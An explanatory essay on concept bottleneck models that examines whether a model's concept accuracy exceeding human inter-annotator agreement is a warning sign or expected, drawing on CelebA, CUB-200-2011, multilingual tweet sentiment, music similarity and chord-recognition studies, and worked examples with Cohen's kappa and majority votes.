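# When a model predicts concepts better than human annotators agree on them

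## Concept labels, human agreement and the comparison with a model

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that explains its output through properties with ordinary names, called concepts. Given a photograph of a bird, it computes scores for concepts such as "curved beak" or "black wing" and predicts the species from those scores. A concept label is a person's judgement that a concept is present or absent in an image, and a model's concept accuracy is the share of these labels that it predicts correctly. People who look at the same photograph often disagree about whether a beak is curved, yet a model sometimes matches the recorded labels more often than people match one another. It is not obvious what such an accuracy means, or whether it can be compared with the rate of human agreement.

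CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, labels every image with 40 yes-or-no attributes, several of which *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses as concepts. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues had two annotators label 1,000 of the images independently. The two gave different answers on "high cheekbones" for 512 images, on "pointy nose" for 490 and on "oval face" for 466, so they agreed about half the time, roughly as often as if they had guessed at random. Classifiers match the dataset's own labels considerably more often. One network in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) matches them on 86.6% of images for high cheekbones, 72.7% for pointy nose and 70.9% for oval face. Older networks could do this too, as the error rates in *MOON* (2016) correspond to accuracies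 of 87.0%, 76.5% and 75.7% on the same three attributes.

### The concept bottleneck model

The best-known design of this kind is the concept bottleneck model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it from older systems for recognising faces and animals. A function *g* maps an image *x* to a list of concept scores, and a function *f* maps those scores to the final output, so the whole model is *f*(*g*(*x*)). The concept scores are the only information about the image that *f* receives. Developers can train the two parts separately, train *g* first and then fit *f* to its outputs, or train both together with a weight that sets how much concept errors count relative to class errors.

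Koh and colleagues built such models for two tasks. One model grades arthritis from knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. The other uses 112 concepts to identify the species in CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird. With either model, a user can overwrite a concept score and have *f* recompute the result, which is called an intervention. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the x-ray can set that score to zero and see whether the grade changes.

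The architecture makes the output depend on the concept scores, but it does not guarantee that the score named "bone spur" has anything to do with bone spurs. Koh and colleagues treat concept accuracy as an estimate of how well the predicted concepts line up with the "true concepts". If accuracy were perfect on every possible input, each score would measure the concept it is named after. If accuracy is low, there is no reason to expect an intervention to do anything sensible. Their experiments give this some support. When they trained an x-ray model with too little weight on the concepts, its scores fitted the labels less well, and replacing them with the correct values made its grades slightly worse. But they also found two versions of *f* that responded quite differently to interventions despite similar concept accuracy, and they concluded that accuracy alone does not determine how well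 interventions will work. They add in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still have high concept accuracy if the test images share them.

The test set contains one annotator's labels for each image, which may differ from the true concepts. Where a second annotator would have chosen a different label, the model's agreement with the first is weaker evidence that it is right about the beak or the bone.

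### Who supplies the labels

The way concepts are labelled varies a lot, even within a single dataset. For the knee x-rays, two expert readers judged the two concepts about joint space narrowing, and certain disagreements went to a third reader. Only one reader judged each of the other eight concepts. For the birds, Koh and colleagues report that each annotation came from one crowdworker with no particular expertise, and that one worker might call a belly red where another would call it rufous. They dealt with this noise by taking a majority vote across the images of each species and applying the winning label to all of them.

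A consensus label combines several annotators' judgements, usually by majority vote. The annotators have normally all looked at the same image, but the vote on the birds pools judgements about different photographs.

CelebA's labels are harder to assess because its creators said only that a professional labelling company annotated the images. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) notes that the documentation contains little information about who assigned the labels, how they handled ambiguous cases or how consistently they worked. A manual check in *MAAD-Face* (2020) found the labels about 85% correct across all attributes, but this figure is only indicative.

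Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) note in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* that the original files of the bird data do not record who gave each label, so nobody can measure how reliable the individual workers were. The files do include a rough confidence rating ("guessing", "probably" or "definitely"). To get more detailed ratings, Collins and colleagues recruited 89 people, each of whom labelled two photographs for all 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, giving probabilities instead of yes or no. Most of them judged their own accuracy reasonably well, but a few judged it very poorly. Some of the disagreement has causes other than carelessness. If the bird's tail is out of sight, for example, an expert cannot tell its shape from the photograph any better than a novice can.

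### Agreement, F1 and kappa

Pairwise agreement, the simplest measure of how consistently two annotators label, is the share of items on which they give the same label. It is easy to overinterpret because chance alone can make it high. Wu and colleagues calculate the agreement expected by chance. If labels are random and "present" and "absent" are equally common, two sets of labels agree on 50% of items. If 90% of the labels in each set are "absent", they agree on 82%, because both are "absent" 81% of the time and both "present" another 1%. A concept's base rate is the share of items in a dataset labelled "present", and a low base rate raises agreement even when both annotators label at random.

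Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets it out,

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement that chance would give, worked out from how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. Papers on classifiers more often report F1, which combines precision (how many of the "present" predictions are right) with recall (how many of the "present" labels the model finds). F1 takes no account of the items that both sides call absent.

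Suppose annotators A and B label 100 photographs for "curved beak". The counts below are invented.

| Case | Both "present" | Only A "present" | Only B "present" | Both "absent" | Agreement | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common concept | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Rare concept | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Rare concept, A always "absent" | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 80% | 0 | 0 |

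For the rare concept, each annotator says "present" 20 times in 100. Chance agreement is therefore 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. The arithmetic is the same if A is a model and B is the recorded labels, and the agreement column is then the model's accuracy.

The same 100 photographs can yield an accuracy of 80% and a kappa of 0.375, so comparing a model's accuracy with a human kappa can't show that the model did better. In published results, the gap between accuracy and other measures varies and can be just as wide. Koh and colleagues' bird models have a concept error of about 0.03, or an accuracy of 97%, and an F1 of 0.92. For "narrow eyes", the network in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* has an accuracy of 90.9% and an F1 of 49.3%. In *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?* (2019), a study of which words people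 treat as the everyday level of a category, one test of a classifier against a single annotator gave an accuracy of 0.62 and a kappa of 0.12, which is close to chance.

This bears on the faces. The accuracy, precision and recall of the 2025 network together fix the base rates in its test images, which come to about 45% for high cheekbones and 28% for each of the other two. A rule that answered "absent" every time would then score about 55% on high cheekbones and 72% on pointy nose and oval face. The network's 72.7% for pointy nose is hardly above that, and its 70.9% for oval face is below it, partly because its training gave extra weight to the rarer answer. Kappa between network and labels works out at roughly 0.73, 0.34 and 0.27 for the three attributes in turn. Most of the apparent lead over the annotators on noses and face shapes could be had without looking at a face. High cheekbones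 is the case that still needs explaining. (A human kappa to set beside these would require knowing how often each of Wu and colleagues' annotators said "present", and the counts of disagreement do not reveal it.)

### Who is compared with whom

Using one metric throughout removes only part of the confusion, because people report four different comparisons as agreement or accuracy: one human with another, one human with the consensus, a model with one human, and a model with the consensus. Their scores can differ widely on the same data.

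*Predicting ConceptNet Path Quality Using Crowdsourced Assessments of Naturalness* (2019) reports a study in which 16 people answered each of 59 questions about which of two chains of associations seemed more natural. People were often split, so a predictor that always gave the majority's answer would match 70.1% of the individual answers. The same predictions would match the majority's answer every time, ties aside. The paper nonetheless describes agreement between annotators as an upper bound on performance. James passes on the opposite advice, that nobody should treat it as a hard ceiling. The best score a model can expect against noisy labels (the noise ceiling) does depend on which labels are used.

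*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) gives three of the four figures for the birds. The consensus there is the species vote.

| Pairing | Share of matching labels on the bird data |
|---|---|
| One human with another | not available: one annotator per image |
| One human with the consensus | about 82% |
| Concept bottleneck model with one human | about 80% |
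| Concept bottleneck model with the consensus | about 95% |

The last two rows are for separately trained versions of the model, each scored on the kind of label it learned from. Comparing 95% with 82% makes the model look well ahead of the annotators, but the 80% looks unremarkable, even though it comes from the same architecture and photographs. The 95% and 82% are at least measured against the same target, though that target is peculiar because an annotator who correctly reports that no black wing is visible counts as wrong if annotators labelled most birds of that species as having one.

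The mismatch is worse for the faces. Wu and colleagues compared two human annotators with each other, using cropped pictures. The classifiers were scored against labels from different people, and each label may come from one person or several. These labels are also more consistent than the agreement between the two annotators would suggest. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of duplicate pictures in CelebA, and the label for high cheekbones differed within only 343 of them, about 7%. The company's staff seem to have applied their standard for high cheekbones with some consistency, and a classifier can learn that standard whether or not two outside annotators share it.

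Claims that a model has beaten human agreement usually compare how well two annotators agree with each other to how well the model agrees with the annotators' consensus. Some researchers take such a result as a warning that the model must be using something besides the visible concept, such as the species or the annotators' habits. The result may instead be normal, because a consensus cancels out individual mistakes and a model trained on many labels can match it more closely than any one annotator does. Human agreement may also be the wrong ceiling, since agreement between two people does not limit a score against a consensus. The score means little until someone has worked out what does limit it.

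## The case for treating it as a warning

No instrument measures whether a nose is pointy the way a thermometer measures temperature. A nose is pointy if people would call it pointy, and where they disagree there may be nothing further for a model to be right about. The suspicious reading of high concept accuracy starts from this premise. If people who look at the same face give the same answer only some of the time, then the picture and the meaning of the word determine the answer only some of the time. On this reading, a model that predicts the recorded labels more reliably than that must also be relying on something else, such as the habits of the people who supplied them.

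In CelebA, classifiers match the labels for "high cheekbones" on about 87% of images, while Wu and colleagues' two annotators agreed on about half. On the suspicious reading, the classifiers have learned how one labelling company used the phrase, since they cannot be better judges of cheekbones than people are when people's judgement is the only standard. Anyone who finds "high cheekbones" in a model's explanation will take the words in their ordinary sense and may be misled.

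The premise fits some concepts better than others. Flexer and Grill (2016), in *The Problem of Limited Inter-rater Agreement in Modelling Music Similarity*, relay the argument that music does not exist without human listening, so nothing outside listeners' judgements could serve as the truth about it. But a bird's wing has a colour whatever anyone says about it, and someone holding the bird could correct someone looking at a photograph. Some disagreement about wing colour is therefore error, and a model could be right where an annotator was wrong.

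### Where the upper limit comes from

Researchers in natural language processing have often treated human agreement as the upper limit on a system's performance. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, searched for the origin of this idea. They collected six explicit statements of it, some by the field's most prominent researchers, and none cited a source. A professional literature search service could not find one either. Boguslav and Cohen suggest that the practice of measuring agreement grew out of logical positivism, a philosophical movement that tied the meaning of a statement to what observation could verify. Nobody can observe the meaning of a sentence directly, so researchers ask several people and treat their agreement as a sign that the judgement is more than one person's opinion.

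The six statements do not all make the same claim. Ormandjieva, Hussain and Kosseim call average agreement an upper bound "on the accuracy of any classifier". Resnik and Lin write, more carefully, that agreement "defines the upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance", and Gale, Church and Yarowsky say something similar. Under the more careful version, a system may be better than its score can show. It may also score above human agreement, but that score would no longer be evidence that the system judges the concept well, which is reason enough to treat it as a warning.

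Boguslav and Cohen themselves reject the limit, partly because they found 20 systems that had exceeded it. Some of the researchers who reported such results treated them as oddities and blamed a badly defined task, an inherently difficult one, poor guidelines or, commonly, poor annotators. These explanations are compatible with the limit, because they imply that better annotators would have agreed more and the system would then have scored below their agreement.

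### A test on 1.6 million tweets

The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) is that annotator agreement limits model performance. Its 83 annotators labelled over 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages as negative, neutral or positive. About 15% of the tweets were labelled twice, either by the same annotator or by two different ones. The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and has the same scale as kappa. The version it uses treats confusing negative with positive as four times as serious as confusing either with neutral.

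They then used alpha to score a classifier against the labels, most of which came from a single annotator. This makes the comparison fairer than most, because it compares how well one human agrees with another to how well a model agrees with, mostly, one human. Five of the languages had only one annotator, so they have no agreement figure. The table shows the other eight, along with three collections from the group's earlier projects.

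| Dataset | Two annotators | Same annotator twice | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian Facebook comments | 0.673 | 0.854 | 0.562 |
| English | 0.613 | 0.739 | 0.516 |
| Polish | 0.571 | 0.757 | 0.528 |
| Tweets on the environment | 0.510 | 0.720 | 0.397 |
| Slovenian | 0.485 | 0.683 | 0.443 |
| Tweets on Dow Jones shares | 0.438 | 0.815 | 0.475 |
| Bulgarian | 0.367 | 0.719 | 0.375 |
| German | 0.344 | 0.666 | 0.425 |
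| Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian | 0.329 | 0.763 | 0.465 |
| Albanian | 0.126 | 0.447 | 0.127 |
| Spanish | 0.121 | 0.245 | 0.110 |

Where the annotators agreed reasonably well, the results look much as we would expect if their agreement limited the classifier's performance. The Polish classifier stopped improving at about 150,000 tweets, when it was within 0.04 of the annotators' agreement. The English classifier was further below its annotators' agreement and was still improving when it had used all the available tweets.

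The classifier comes out ahead on five datasets, but most of these leads are very small or unreliable. For Albanian and Bulgarian, they are far smaller than the margin of error. For the tweets about shares, a later and larger round of double labelling gave an agreement of 0.482, slightly above the classifier's score. The agreement figure for the combined Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian data comes from 1,880 Serbian tweets alone, while one person consistently labelled all the Croatian and Bosnian tweets. When Mozetič and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each language, the Serbian one only matched its annotators' agreement and the Croatian one reached 0.590. Much of the apparent lead on the combined data came from comparing agreement on one set of tweets with accuracy on another.

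The German result is harder to dismiss. Two people labelled over 90% of the tweets, and when they relabelled tweets they had already seen, one was much less consistent than the other (0.590 against 0.760). Mozetič and colleagues blame poor annotation, which explains why the two agreed so little, but not why a classifier trained on their labels agreed with them more than they agreed with each other.

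They also propose a rule of thumb that agreement below 0.4 is too low to serve as a limit. The classifier came out ahead only on languages below that cutoff. But they chose the cutoff after seeing these same datasets, so the rule excludes the exceptions without being tested by them.

The column for annotators who labelled the same tweet twice may be the best evidence for suspicion. Annotators match their own earlier labels far more often than they match a colleague's, which suggests that each has their own fairly stable standard. A classifier that learned one annotator's standard could score well above the agreement between annotators without getting better at judging sentiment as people in general see it. The Croatian classifier's 0.590 may be an example, but there was only one Croatian annotator, so it is impossible to know how many other people would share that standard.

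### Music and the subjectivity ceiling

Researchers who study music software have long had the same worry. In one task at MIREX, an annual evaluation of such software, each program picks songs that should sound similar to a given song, and listeners grade the matches. Flexer (2014), in *On inter-rater agreement in audio music similarity*, analysed the 2006 round, the only one in which three listeners graded every pair. Their grades, on a scale from 0 to 10, correlated at only 0.37 to 0.43. When one listener gave a pair at least 9, the other two gave it 6.54 on average, which Flexer takes as the highest average any program could reach.

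The best program of 2006 averaged 4.30. The best of 2009 averaged the equivalent of 6.46, which is statistically indistinguishable from the limit, and no later winner up to 2013 did as well. Flexer concludes that this test could not detect an improvement on the 2009 program, because "any additional performance will be lost in the variance" between listeners. Flexer and Grill say more generally and more bluntly that models that exceed the level of human agreement are "not meaningful".

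Both the limit and the claim that a program reached it are less certain than this makes them sound. From 2007 onwards the organisers used a different mix of songs and only one listener per pair, so the limit and the scores come from different sets of songs. Flexer guessed that the true limit for the later, more varied songs would be lower, but when Flexer and Grill reweighted the 2006 data to give each genre equal importance, the limit came out slightly higher. They also pooled the 2009 program's results over all its appearances up to 2014. Its average was about nine points out of 100 below its 2009 peak and clearly under the limit, so 2009 may have been a lucky year. A program could also beat 6.54 by picking only songs that every listener found similar, so that figure is not strictly a maximum.

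Flexer and Grill found much the same in a second task, dividing songs into sections. The best program scored significantly below human agreement overall, but the difference was not significant on classical and world music, where annotators agree least. These studies give reason to be suspicious of a score above human agreement, but none of the programs in them clearly achieved one.

The usual example is chord recognition. In *Annotator subjectivity in harmony annotations of popular music*, Koops, de Haas and colleagues (2019) had four professional musicians transcribe the chords of the same 50 pop songs by ear. Two transcriptions matched for 73% of a song on average when every chord was reduced to major, minor or none, and for 54% when sevenths and inversions were included. The best systems at MIREX in 2017 scored about ten points above this "subjectivity ceiling". Koops and colleagues suggest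 that systems can now "tune themselves to particular annotators' idiosyncrasies", which they also call overfitting to a single subjective annotation.

In the transcriptions, one such idiosyncrasy might be which instrument an annotator tends to follow. In a passage of Rick James's "Super Freak", the bass guitar riff suggests a chord on D and the piano part a chord on A. Guitarists more often wrote down the chords of the guitar part, and pianists those of the piano part. Neither choice is a mistake, but a system trained on one person's transcriptions could learn that person's tendency, which would raise its score without making it any better at recognizing harmony.

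However, the ten points come from scoring systems and annotators on different things. The 73% is the agreement between annotators on their 50 songs. MIREX scored the systems on whole collections of songs, each against its own reference transcription. Two of these collections overlap with the 50 songs and use references from the Billboard dataset, for which one person merged two experts' transcriptions. Koops and colleagues also scored their annotators against the Billboard references for the 50 songs, which allows a closer comparison.

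| Level of detail | Annotators with each other | Annotators with Billboard reference | Best system, Billboard 2012 | Best system, Billboard 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major or minor | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Major or minor, with inversions | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Sevenths | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Sevenths, with inversions | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

When systems and annotators are both scored against the Billboard reference, the systems lead on major and minor chords by nine points on one collection and one point on the other, and they have no lead on sevenths. Annotators disagree most about these detailed chords, so a system that mainly copied personal habits might be expected to do especially well on them, although they may also be harder for software to recognise. The nine-point lead could reflect an easier set of songs. Billboard is also a standard training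 set for chord recognition, and a system that had trained on any of the test songs would score higher as a result.

Measuring the surplus properly would require running the systems on the same 50 songs and scoring both the systems and the annotators against the same reference. Until someone does this, the size of the surplus is unknown, and tuning to particular annotators is a reasonable guess at its cause.

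### From suspicion to an alarm

Hajič and Pecina (2017), in *In Search of a Dataset for Handwritten Optical Music Recognition*, introduced MUSCIMA++, a collection of 140 pages of handwritten sheet music with 91,255 symbols marked by hand. They write that a system that does better than the average agreement between annotators may be overfitting, meaning that it has learned peculiarities of the data used to check it, or may have "merely learned to compensate for annotator mistakes". They advise investigating unexpectedly high scores before deciding which has happened.

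Their own figures show why this is sensible. Seven annotators marked up the same page, and the average F1 between them was 0.89. After a round of checks and corrections it was 0.97. A system that scored 0.93 would look suspicious beside the first number and unremarkable beside the second, though the page and the people are the same. Sheet music is also an easy case, because anyone who reads music can look again and see whether a mark is a sharp. Most of the original disagreement was correctable error, which is exactly what a system might learn to compensate for. (The second figure may flatter the annotators a little, since the same checking process had gone over all their work.)

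In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) bases an automatic warning on an estimate of how well any classifier could predict the labels in GoEmotions, a collection of short texts, each labelled by three or four people with 27 emotions or "neutral" as the options. Inoshita accepts that agreement between annotators is not an upper bound, and instead uses a limit that depends on how the whole population of annotators would divide over each text. If 70% of them would choose "anger", a model that sees only the text can expect to match a randomly chosen annotator at most 70% of the time. Inoshita splits each text's annotators into two groups, using one group's labels to estimate the limit and the other's to score the classifier, so that chance features of the same labels don't affect both.

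If a classifier still beats the limit by more than the statistical margin, a fixed rule allows three explanations: the limit was underestimated, the test labels leaked to the classifier, or the limit and the score were calculated from different kinds of label, such as individual answers and majority votes. The rule excludes superhuman performance, which makes sense because this kind of limit already assumes a predictor that knows exactly how people's answers would split.

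This is a much better argument than the one from pairwise agreement, but it depends on a number that is very hard to estimate. Three or four labels are weak evidence of how everybody would divide. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, Inoshita estimated the lowest possible error rate at 26% with one statistical method and 39% with another. The estimated share of a classifier's errors that no model could avoid ranged from 0.38 to 1.03 across methods. A share above 1 means that the classifier made fewer errors than the supposed minimum, so the choice of method alone can determine whether a model appears to beat the limit. The only claim Inoshita considers safe is that at least about a third of the errors of one representative classifier are unavoidable. Of the three explanations that the rule allows, only leaked labels would be a fault in how the model got its score, since the other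 two are faults in the comparison.

### What the argument needs

The warning is informative about a concept-based model only if the limit is correct. The limit has to come from the same images as the model's score and refer to the same kind of label. This was not the case for the chord systems or for some of the tweets.

The argument also holds only if the surplus doesn't come from averaging out human error. Suppose annotators mostly share an idea of what a curved beak is but sometimes misjudge one or click the wrong box. A model could then learn the shared idea without reproducing the mistakes. This is possible even if people are the only authority on a concept, because the authority could lie in what most people would say, or in what they would say on a second look, and a single annotator's label is only a rough guide to either.

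Averaging can only recover a standard that the annotators share, though, and Wu and colleagues' two annotators showed little sign of sharing one for high cheekbones. Two people are a small sample and may have understood the phrase in unusual ways. But if other pairs agreed no more than these two did, the classifiers would have to be predicting the company's own standard, and the warning would be justified.

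## The case for treating it as normal

Two annotators disagree about the beak in a photograph when one of them makes a mistake and the other doesn't. A model and an annotator disagree for the same reason. So a model that makes fewer mistakes than a person will agree with each annotator more often than the annotators agree with each other, even if it judges the beak from the same evidence they do.

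A model can err less than the people who labelled its training data because it learns from thousands of labels at once. If one annotator mislabels a beak, correct labels for similar beaks outnumber the mistake, and nothing in the photograph predicts the mistake, so the model learns the pattern that most of the labels follow. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2023) trace this idea to a 1970 paper on clinical judgement by Goldberg, who found that simple models trained to imitate experts could be more accurate than the experts on new cases.

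### A worked example

Suppose that every beak in a set of photographs either is or is not curved, and that each annotator gets it right 85% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that knowing one annotator was wrong about a photograph gives no clue to whether another was. Two annotators give the same label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745

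Any two annotators agree with each other 74.5% of the time. A model that always labels beaks correctly agrees with an annotator whenever the annotator is right, which is 85% of the time. This is 10.5 points higher than the agreement between annotators.

The lead grows when the model is scored against a consensus label. A majority vote of five annotators is wrong only if at least three of them are, which happens for 2.7% of photographs. The perfect model therefore matches the vote 97.3% of the time, while a sixth annotator matches it only 83.1% of the time (0.85 × 0.973 + 0.15 × 0.027). The table adds a mediocre model whose errors are also independent of the annotators'.

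| | Beaks judged correctly | Match with one annotator | Match with majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | 85% | 74.5% | 83.1% |
| Mediocre model | 76% | 68.2% | 74.6% |
| Perfect model | 100% | 85.0% | 97.3% |

The mediocre model is clearly worse than any of the annotators, but its score against the majority is 74.6%, just above their pairwise agreement of 74.5%. Comparing those two figures makes the model seem better than people. The right comparison is with the annotators' leave-one-out agreement of 83.1%, which a model can exceed only if it is right more than 85% of the time.

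Saralajew and colleagues report a gap between annotators and model on the bird data when both are scored against the species vote. This gap is about as wide as the one in the last column. Averaging alone could produce it, although the species vote pools labels from different photographs.

### When people are the only authority

The example assumes that every beak has a true answer, but pointy noses may not. Suppose that 70% of people would call a certain nose pointy. Two people chosen at random give the same answer 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always predicts "pointy" agrees with 70% of people. The model does better without any information that people lack, because it never predicts the minority's answer. So a model can beat pairwise agreement using only the picture, even if some pictures don't determine the answer.

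Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this with simulated annotators. Each item had a single value, *x*, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and an annotator labelled it "present" with probability 1 / (1 + e^−x). That probability was 50% for an item with *x* = 0 and 88% for one with *x* = 2. Two annotators each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled all 100 test items. Richie and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, a simple model of such probabilities, to the training labels.

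Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58. The corresponding kappas were about 0.35 and 0.16. The comparison is fair because it uses the same measure for both and scores the model against single annotators rather than a cleaner consensus. Both annotators followed the same rule, so the result would be the same if one person had labelled the test items twice. A model can in principle agree with someone more than they agree with themselves, although none of Mozetič and colleagues' tweet classifiers did.

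In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues made the annotators more realistic in three ways:

- **Bias:** one annotator was more inclined to say "present" than the other.
- **Determinism:** the annotators became more consistent, which raised their kappa to levels common in published work.
- **A missing variable:** the annotators also used a second value, which the model never saw.

They also tried a noisy model, which picked its answers at random according to its estimated probabilities. They ran each of the 54 combinations 400 times.

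The model's lead over the annotators grew, rather than shrank, as their biases diverged, because it learned a threshold between theirs that was closer to each of them than they were to one another. This could explain the classifier's lead on the German tweets, but nobody has checked whether it does.

The annotators beat the model in only eight of the 54 combinations. The model lacked the second variable in all eight, and seven of them also involved the noisy model. Most real classifiers always give their most probable answer, so the eighth case is more informative. In that case, the annotators were very consistent and had no bias, and the missing variable mattered as much as the experiment allowed. When the annotators had a small bias and the missing variable was less important, the model beat them even though their kappa was 0.61.

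The belief that human agreement sets a ceiling has had practical drawbacks. Richie and colleagues give the example of SimLex-999, a dataset of word similarities. Hill and colleagues built it in 2015, partly because systems had already reached the level of human agreement on older datasets. If that level was not a ceiling, researchers could still have used the older datasets to measure progress.

In all of these simulations, the model received either the same value as the annotators or one of the two values they used. The simulations show that averaging alone can produce a surplus, but a real model may be using other information.

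### Trained models that outscore their labels

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) produced a similar effect with CUB-200-2011 in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*. They flipped each concept label with a fixed probability and trained concept bottleneck models on the result. With 20% of the labels flipped, a model whose two parts they trained separately had a concept accuracy of 91.6%, although only 80% of its training labels were correct. With 40% flipped, the accuracy was 85.4%. These scores must be against the original labels, since no model could predict which labels had been flipped.

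The second score is less impressive than it looks. The accuracy and F1 that Koh and colleagues report for their bird models imply that only about a fifth of the labels are "present", so a model that always answered "absent" would score about 80%. Park and colleagues' model identified 74.3% of the species correctly with clean labels, half with 20% of the labels flipped, and only 4.0% with 40% flipped. At 40%, its concept scores had lost most of the information that distinguishes one bird from another.

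Whether the model averages out the errors also depends on how developers train it. When Park and colleagues trained both parts together, concept accuracy fell to 78.4% with 20% of the labels flipped and 57.3% with 40% flipped, no better than the labels themselves. They attribute this to the joint training objective, which lowers concept accuracy in order to predict the species. The results are also weak evidence about beaks. If Park and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same labels, as Koh and colleagues did, the model could have recovered the original labels by learning to recognise the species.

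Boguslav and Cohen found 20 published systems that exceeded human agreement, from six papers, four of them biomedical. The systems' median performance was 0.836, while median human agreement was 0.75. In some cases the annotators were bad at the task. One paper covered lie detection in recordings of real trials, which people do only slightly better than chance, so a system with modest skill could easily exceed the annotators' agreement.

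The best example in the collection is a 2015 competition to extract the timeline of a patient's care from clinical notes. Many systems scored at least as high as the agreement between two annotators. A few also scored higher than the annotators' agreement with an adjudicator, who decided the final labels. This second comparison is much closer to a fair one, because both the systems and the annotators had to match the final labels.

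These counterexamples prove that agreement is not a strict limit, but they don't show how often systems exceed it. Boguslav and Cohen found about 100 papers and excluded those in which the annotators did better and those that did not discuss the comparison. Among the systems they collected that fell short, median performance was 0.587 and median agreement was 0.765. Many of the comparisons also used F1 for the system but kappa for the annotators. The two measures are equivalent when chance agreement is close to zero, as it is when people mark phrases in a long text, but not for yes-or-no judgements such as whether a witness is lying.

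Boguslav and Cohen argue that their cases are more than noise because the systems did better on tasks where the annotators agreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But there would be a correlation whether or not the comparisons were fair, because some tasks are easier for both people and software.

### Beating people without an answer key

It would be more useful to know whether a particular model is more accurate than its annotators. Xu and colleagues offer a way to find out from the labels alone, when nobody knows the right answers. It compares two quantities:

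U = √(average agreement over all pairs of annotators)

L = share of items on which the model matches the annotators' majority

Under two assumptions, the annotators' average accuracy is at most U and the model's accuracy is at least L. If L is greater than U, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

The first assumption is that when one annotator is right about an item, another is at least as likely as usual to be right about it. The probability that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. Two annotators agree at least as often as they are both right, so their agreement rate is also at least that product. Averaged over all pairs, the product is the square of the average accuracy, which is why U is a square root.

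The second assumption is that, on items the majority gets wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right label as any particular wrong one. For a yes-or-no concept, this means it is right on at least half of those items. The model's score against the majority therefore can't overstate its accuracy, because the two can differ only because of items the majority gets wrong, and on those the model repeats the majority's mistake no more often than it gives the right label.

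In the worked example, the square root of 0.745 gives a U of 86.3%, slightly above the annotators' true accuracy of 85%. Strictly, the theorem also requires pairing each annotator with themselves, at an agreement of 100%, which raises U to 89.2% with five annotators. Xu and colleagues mostly use the lower version, an approximation that approaches the strict one as the number of annotators grows. Either version sets a threshold far above pairwise agreement, and the mediocre model's 74.6% is well below it.

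They applied the test to two collections of English text, using scores from earlier papers. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. U was 87.9% by the lower version and 90.4% by the strict one. The best model they considered scored 91.9%, and with 10,000 test items they were more than 99.9% confident that it beat the average annotator. For judging whether film reviews are positive or negative, the best model scored 97.1% against a U of 93.9%, but the test set was much smaller and they were at most 62% confident that the model beat the average annotator. No model passed when the task had five grades of sentiment.

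These percentages account only for chance in the choice of test items. They depend on the two assumptions holding, and they don't show whether the test measures the skill people care about. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a position paper on claims that language models surpass people, argues that serious limitations in the benchmarks affect such comparisons.

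Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on two tasks with known answers, naming the most common colour and naming the most common shape in a computer-generated image. Ten people labelled 100 images for each task, and both assumptions held. On the images where most people named the wrong shape, a weak model was right 57.9% of the time and a strong one 89.5%. But the models were trained on separate generated images that the ten people never labelled, so they could not have learned those people's mistakes. A concept-based model, by contrast, usually learns from labels by the same kind of annotators it is later scored against.

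This matters when annotators share a mistake. Suppose the camera angle makes a straight beak look curved to everyone in 10% of the photographs, and annotators get 94.4% of the other photographs right. Each annotator is still right 85% of the time overall, but their pairwise agreement rises to 90.6%. A model that is always right matches an annotator only 85% of the time, which is below human agreement. A model that repeats the shared mistake and makes no others matches an annotator 95% of the time and the majority vote of five annotators 99.9% of the time. According to the theorem, its accuracy should be at least 99.9%, but it is 90% because the second assumption is false.

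### The same score without looking at the beak

Even when the errors are independent and both of Xu and colleagues' assumptions hold, a high score doesn't show that the model detects the concept itself. In the earlier example, where annotators are right 85% of the time, a model could ignore the beak and predict its shape from whether the bird is standing in water. In this invented collection, that prediction matches the true shape of the beak in 92% of the photographs, and the other 8% are no harder for people than the rest.

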